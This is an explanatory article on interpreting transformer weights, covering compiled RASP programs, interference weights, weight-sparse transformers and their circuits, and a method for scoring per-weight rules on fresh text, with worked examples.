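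In this model, the map from rules to weights is complete. The weights from the coordinate for "x" to the coordinate for the mark matter when the current token is "x", and the reason can be read from the program. The same design could mark nouns if a word list replaced "x". *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a hand-written RASP program for a grammar task that begins this way, by looking up each word's part of speech. The program needs four extra lists for verbs because a word such as "liked" can belong to up to four verb types.

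Ordinary training does not reserve a coordinate for each variable. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the 14 coordinates into fewer, and found that six were enough for the task. With eight, the variables the task needs mostly kept a coordinate each, the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the token positions shared overlapping directions. A compressed sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's destination as a single number, whereas the original program used a separate coordinate for every possible destination, so the original labels no longer reliably described the weights.

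Sharing coordinates also produces connections that serve no purpose. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to get the direct effect of every token on every possible next token. The strongest connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection exists because both tokens pass through the same 256 coordinates, and other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Reading large connections as rules would therefore produce a false rule here. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised its prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

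Researchers have also tried to turn trained transformers into programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains transformers under restrictions that allow them to be converted to Python. One small model became about 300 lines of code, but standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Huang and colleagues rewrite an already trained transformer as a program whose initial size is exponential in the number of layers, then prune the program. They accept the result if it reproduces the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This often worked for models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, but failed for models that could not.

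### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead changed the training by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates, so it is harder to spread a concept over many of them. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the main attraction of weight sparsity as certainty that the interactions are sparse, with no interference weights.

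The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it, replacing every other node's activation with its average. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or coordinate that a layer reads or writes. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights connecting them form a circuit. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a similar prediction error.

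The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It resembles agreement between subject and verb, because the closing mark has to match an earlier one across whatever text lies between. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
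3. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

To use invented numbers, suppose the query times the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 97%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.97 or −0.97. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that link the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network, so even here most of the connections do something else or nothing.

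Knowing how a circuit works lets researchers predict its errors. In another circuit, the model decides whether to close one list or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. One bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, so the model should tend to mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close only one list. Gao and colleagues found that both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability make this error on long lists. This result supports the circuit much more strongly than its small size does.

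Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the model's size improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the special training by splitting the matrices of already trained dense models into sparse factors.

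Another option is to restrict activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire on any token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether it fired on an example 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, such as "plan" and "discuss". When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. But the sparse model's weights are not sparse, so even a neuron with a clear role has 256 input weights without rules.

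### Circuits the full model does not use

A small circuit can do a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and repeated the search for circuits. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense ones on two pronoun tasks, but their advantage was less consistent on a question-mark task.

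In one of the pronoun tasks, the model continues sentences like "When Rita went home," with "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the correct continuation became "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, needing about 30 nodes instead of about 10. But the search still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, even though the model can't have learned one for this task.

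The real circuits had problems too. In the full model, an attention head attended to the earlier name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining values were close to zero everywhere except at the name. In the other pronoun task, the search left out sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model got 81% of these right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong. Drori replaced the deleted nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than using average values did but may also have made them less faithful.

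The search can create a mechanism that the original network doesn't have, because it removes nearly the whole network and chooses which parts to remove based on the result. Removing one weight and leaving everything else in place is much less likely to do this.

### From one weight to a scored rule

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this single-weight test to four models. The two sparse ones are Gao and colleagues' Python model and one of Drori's story models. The others are Drori's dense story model and Pythia-70m. For each sampled nonzero weight, they ran the model over a large body of text twice, once intact and once with that weight set to zero. They ranked the tokens by how much the model's predictions changed and kept the top tokens that together accounted for 90% of the total change.

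A language model then wrote 100 candidate rules based on these tokens and their context. Each rule is a short Python function that returns true or false for a given token, and it could also use up to eight tokens on either side. One rule, for a weight in the Python model, returns true if the token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weight to zero and restored it only at the tokens where the rule was true. If the rule is right, the model should then work almost as well as before. They also did the reverse and restored the weight only where the rule was false, which should help very little:

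$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{true}} - E}{E_{\text{off}} - E} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{false}} - E}{E_{\text{off}} - E}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Here $E$ is the average prediction error of the intact model, and $E_{\text{off}}$ is the error with the weight at zero throughout. $E_{\text{true}}$ and $E_{\text{false}}$ are the errors with the weight restored only where the rule is true or only where it is false. The following values are invented, but the size of the effect is realistic:

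| Where the weight is active | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 |
| Nowhere | 2.34040 |
| Only where the rule is true | 2.34004 |
| Only where the rule is false | 2.34034 |

The weight's total effect is 0.00040. Recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.90, and the inverse is 1 − 0.00034/0.00040 = 0.15. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that picks 90% of tokens at random would pass with a score of 0.9, because it would recover about 90% of the effect and leave about 10% for the inverse. With the limit, a random rule scores about 0.5 at most. In the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print, recovery and inverse add up to nearly 1, as expected if the weight's effects at different tokens simply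 add together, so the second measure rarely changes the result.

The "import" and "from" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A weight in Pythia-70m also passed, with the rule that the token is a comma, full stop, quotation mark, brace or backslash. Its recovery was 79% and its inverse 19%. But removing that weight changed the average error by only 0.000033, and when an effect is this small, a different sample of text can easily give a different score.

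### How many rules survive new text

Scores on the text used to write the rules are too high, because the best of 100 candidates scores well partly by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored the chosen rules again on fresh text, and then on ten more samples that did not overlap. In the strictest count, a weight passed only if its score reached 0.75 and was reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The first column matches the ranges of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones in the abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

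| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed the strictest count |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 17 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 9 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5 | 0.4 |

The later abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models but does not name the criterion used. This range is a little below the single check and well above the strictest count, so it matches neither column. The robust rates of 9.6 and 15.0% are safer to quote.

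The two story models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and a training text. The sparse one has about twice as many interpretable weights as the other on a single fresh sample, and more than six times as many under the strictest count. In both sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed. In Pythia only 47% did, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights came from the choice of sample.

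The gap between sparse and dense models arises partly because small effects are harder to measure. A sparse model has few nonzero weights, so each tends to have a larger effect, and rules were more reliable for weights with larger effects. But the dense models' rules were also less reliable among weights with large effects, so measurement does not explain the whole gap. The percentages also exclude zero weights, which need no rule. These make up 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest models, while dense models have none.

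The absolute rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

### A neuron for verbs of speaking

Most of the rules are simple lookups that check, for example, whether the token is a digit or one of the endings "ed", "ing", "s", "es" and "ly". Some also check the neighbouring word. The most detailed example from English is a neuron in the sparse story model whose values are highest on "announced", "whispered" and "said", and lowest on "is" and "are". From its activations alone, it looks like a detector for verbs of speaking.

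The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects and sorted them by their rules:

| Tokens in the rules | Number of weights | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| "said", "whispered", "shouted" and similar verbs | 6 | Raise the neuron's value |
| "thought", "believed", "understood", "thanks" | 3 | Lower it |
| "would", "could" | 1 | Lowers it |
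| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 | Contribute to its negative values |
| "as", "called out", verbs of physical action | 3 | Respond to specific words |

So the neuron separates verbs of speaking from verbs of thinking partly by subtraction. A list of the words that activate it would not reveal this, because the weights for "thought" reduce its activation.

The rules vary in quality. For the "as" weight, recovery was 1.22 and the inverse −0.22. The model did better with this weight restored only at "as" than with it active everywhere, so the weight does slight harm elsewhere. The rule for "would" and "could" fails the test, recovering only 27% of its weight's effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim keep it in the table because it fits the roles of the neighbouring weights, which makes it a reasonable guess.

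### When a weight matters and what it does

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report the project's standard for success, which is a text pattern or Python function that "correctly predicts when this weight matters". This is a narrower claim than "interpretable" suggests, because it covers when a weight matters but not what it does. Two weights that lead from the same coordinate to different neurons could matter at exactly the same tokens, and so have the same rule and score, even if one makes a plural verb more likely and the other makes it less likely. Finding out what a weight does requires following its effect through the neuron to the output, as Gao and colleagues did for closing quotation marks.

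The form of the rules also limits which linguistic functions the method can find. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no rule like "this token is the subject of the sentence", which would be hard to express as a function that checks a few nearby tokens. If a weight carried the information that "keys" is plural past the phrase "to the cabinet", the method would probably count it as uninterpretable, even if what it did was clear. The reported rates are therefore lower bounds, and they reflect word lists and endings more than syntax.

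How well a rule describes a weight can depend heavily on the form the rule is allowed to take. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the Python model from closing a string too early. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing rules to use the eight previous tokens as well raised the best score to 0.83.
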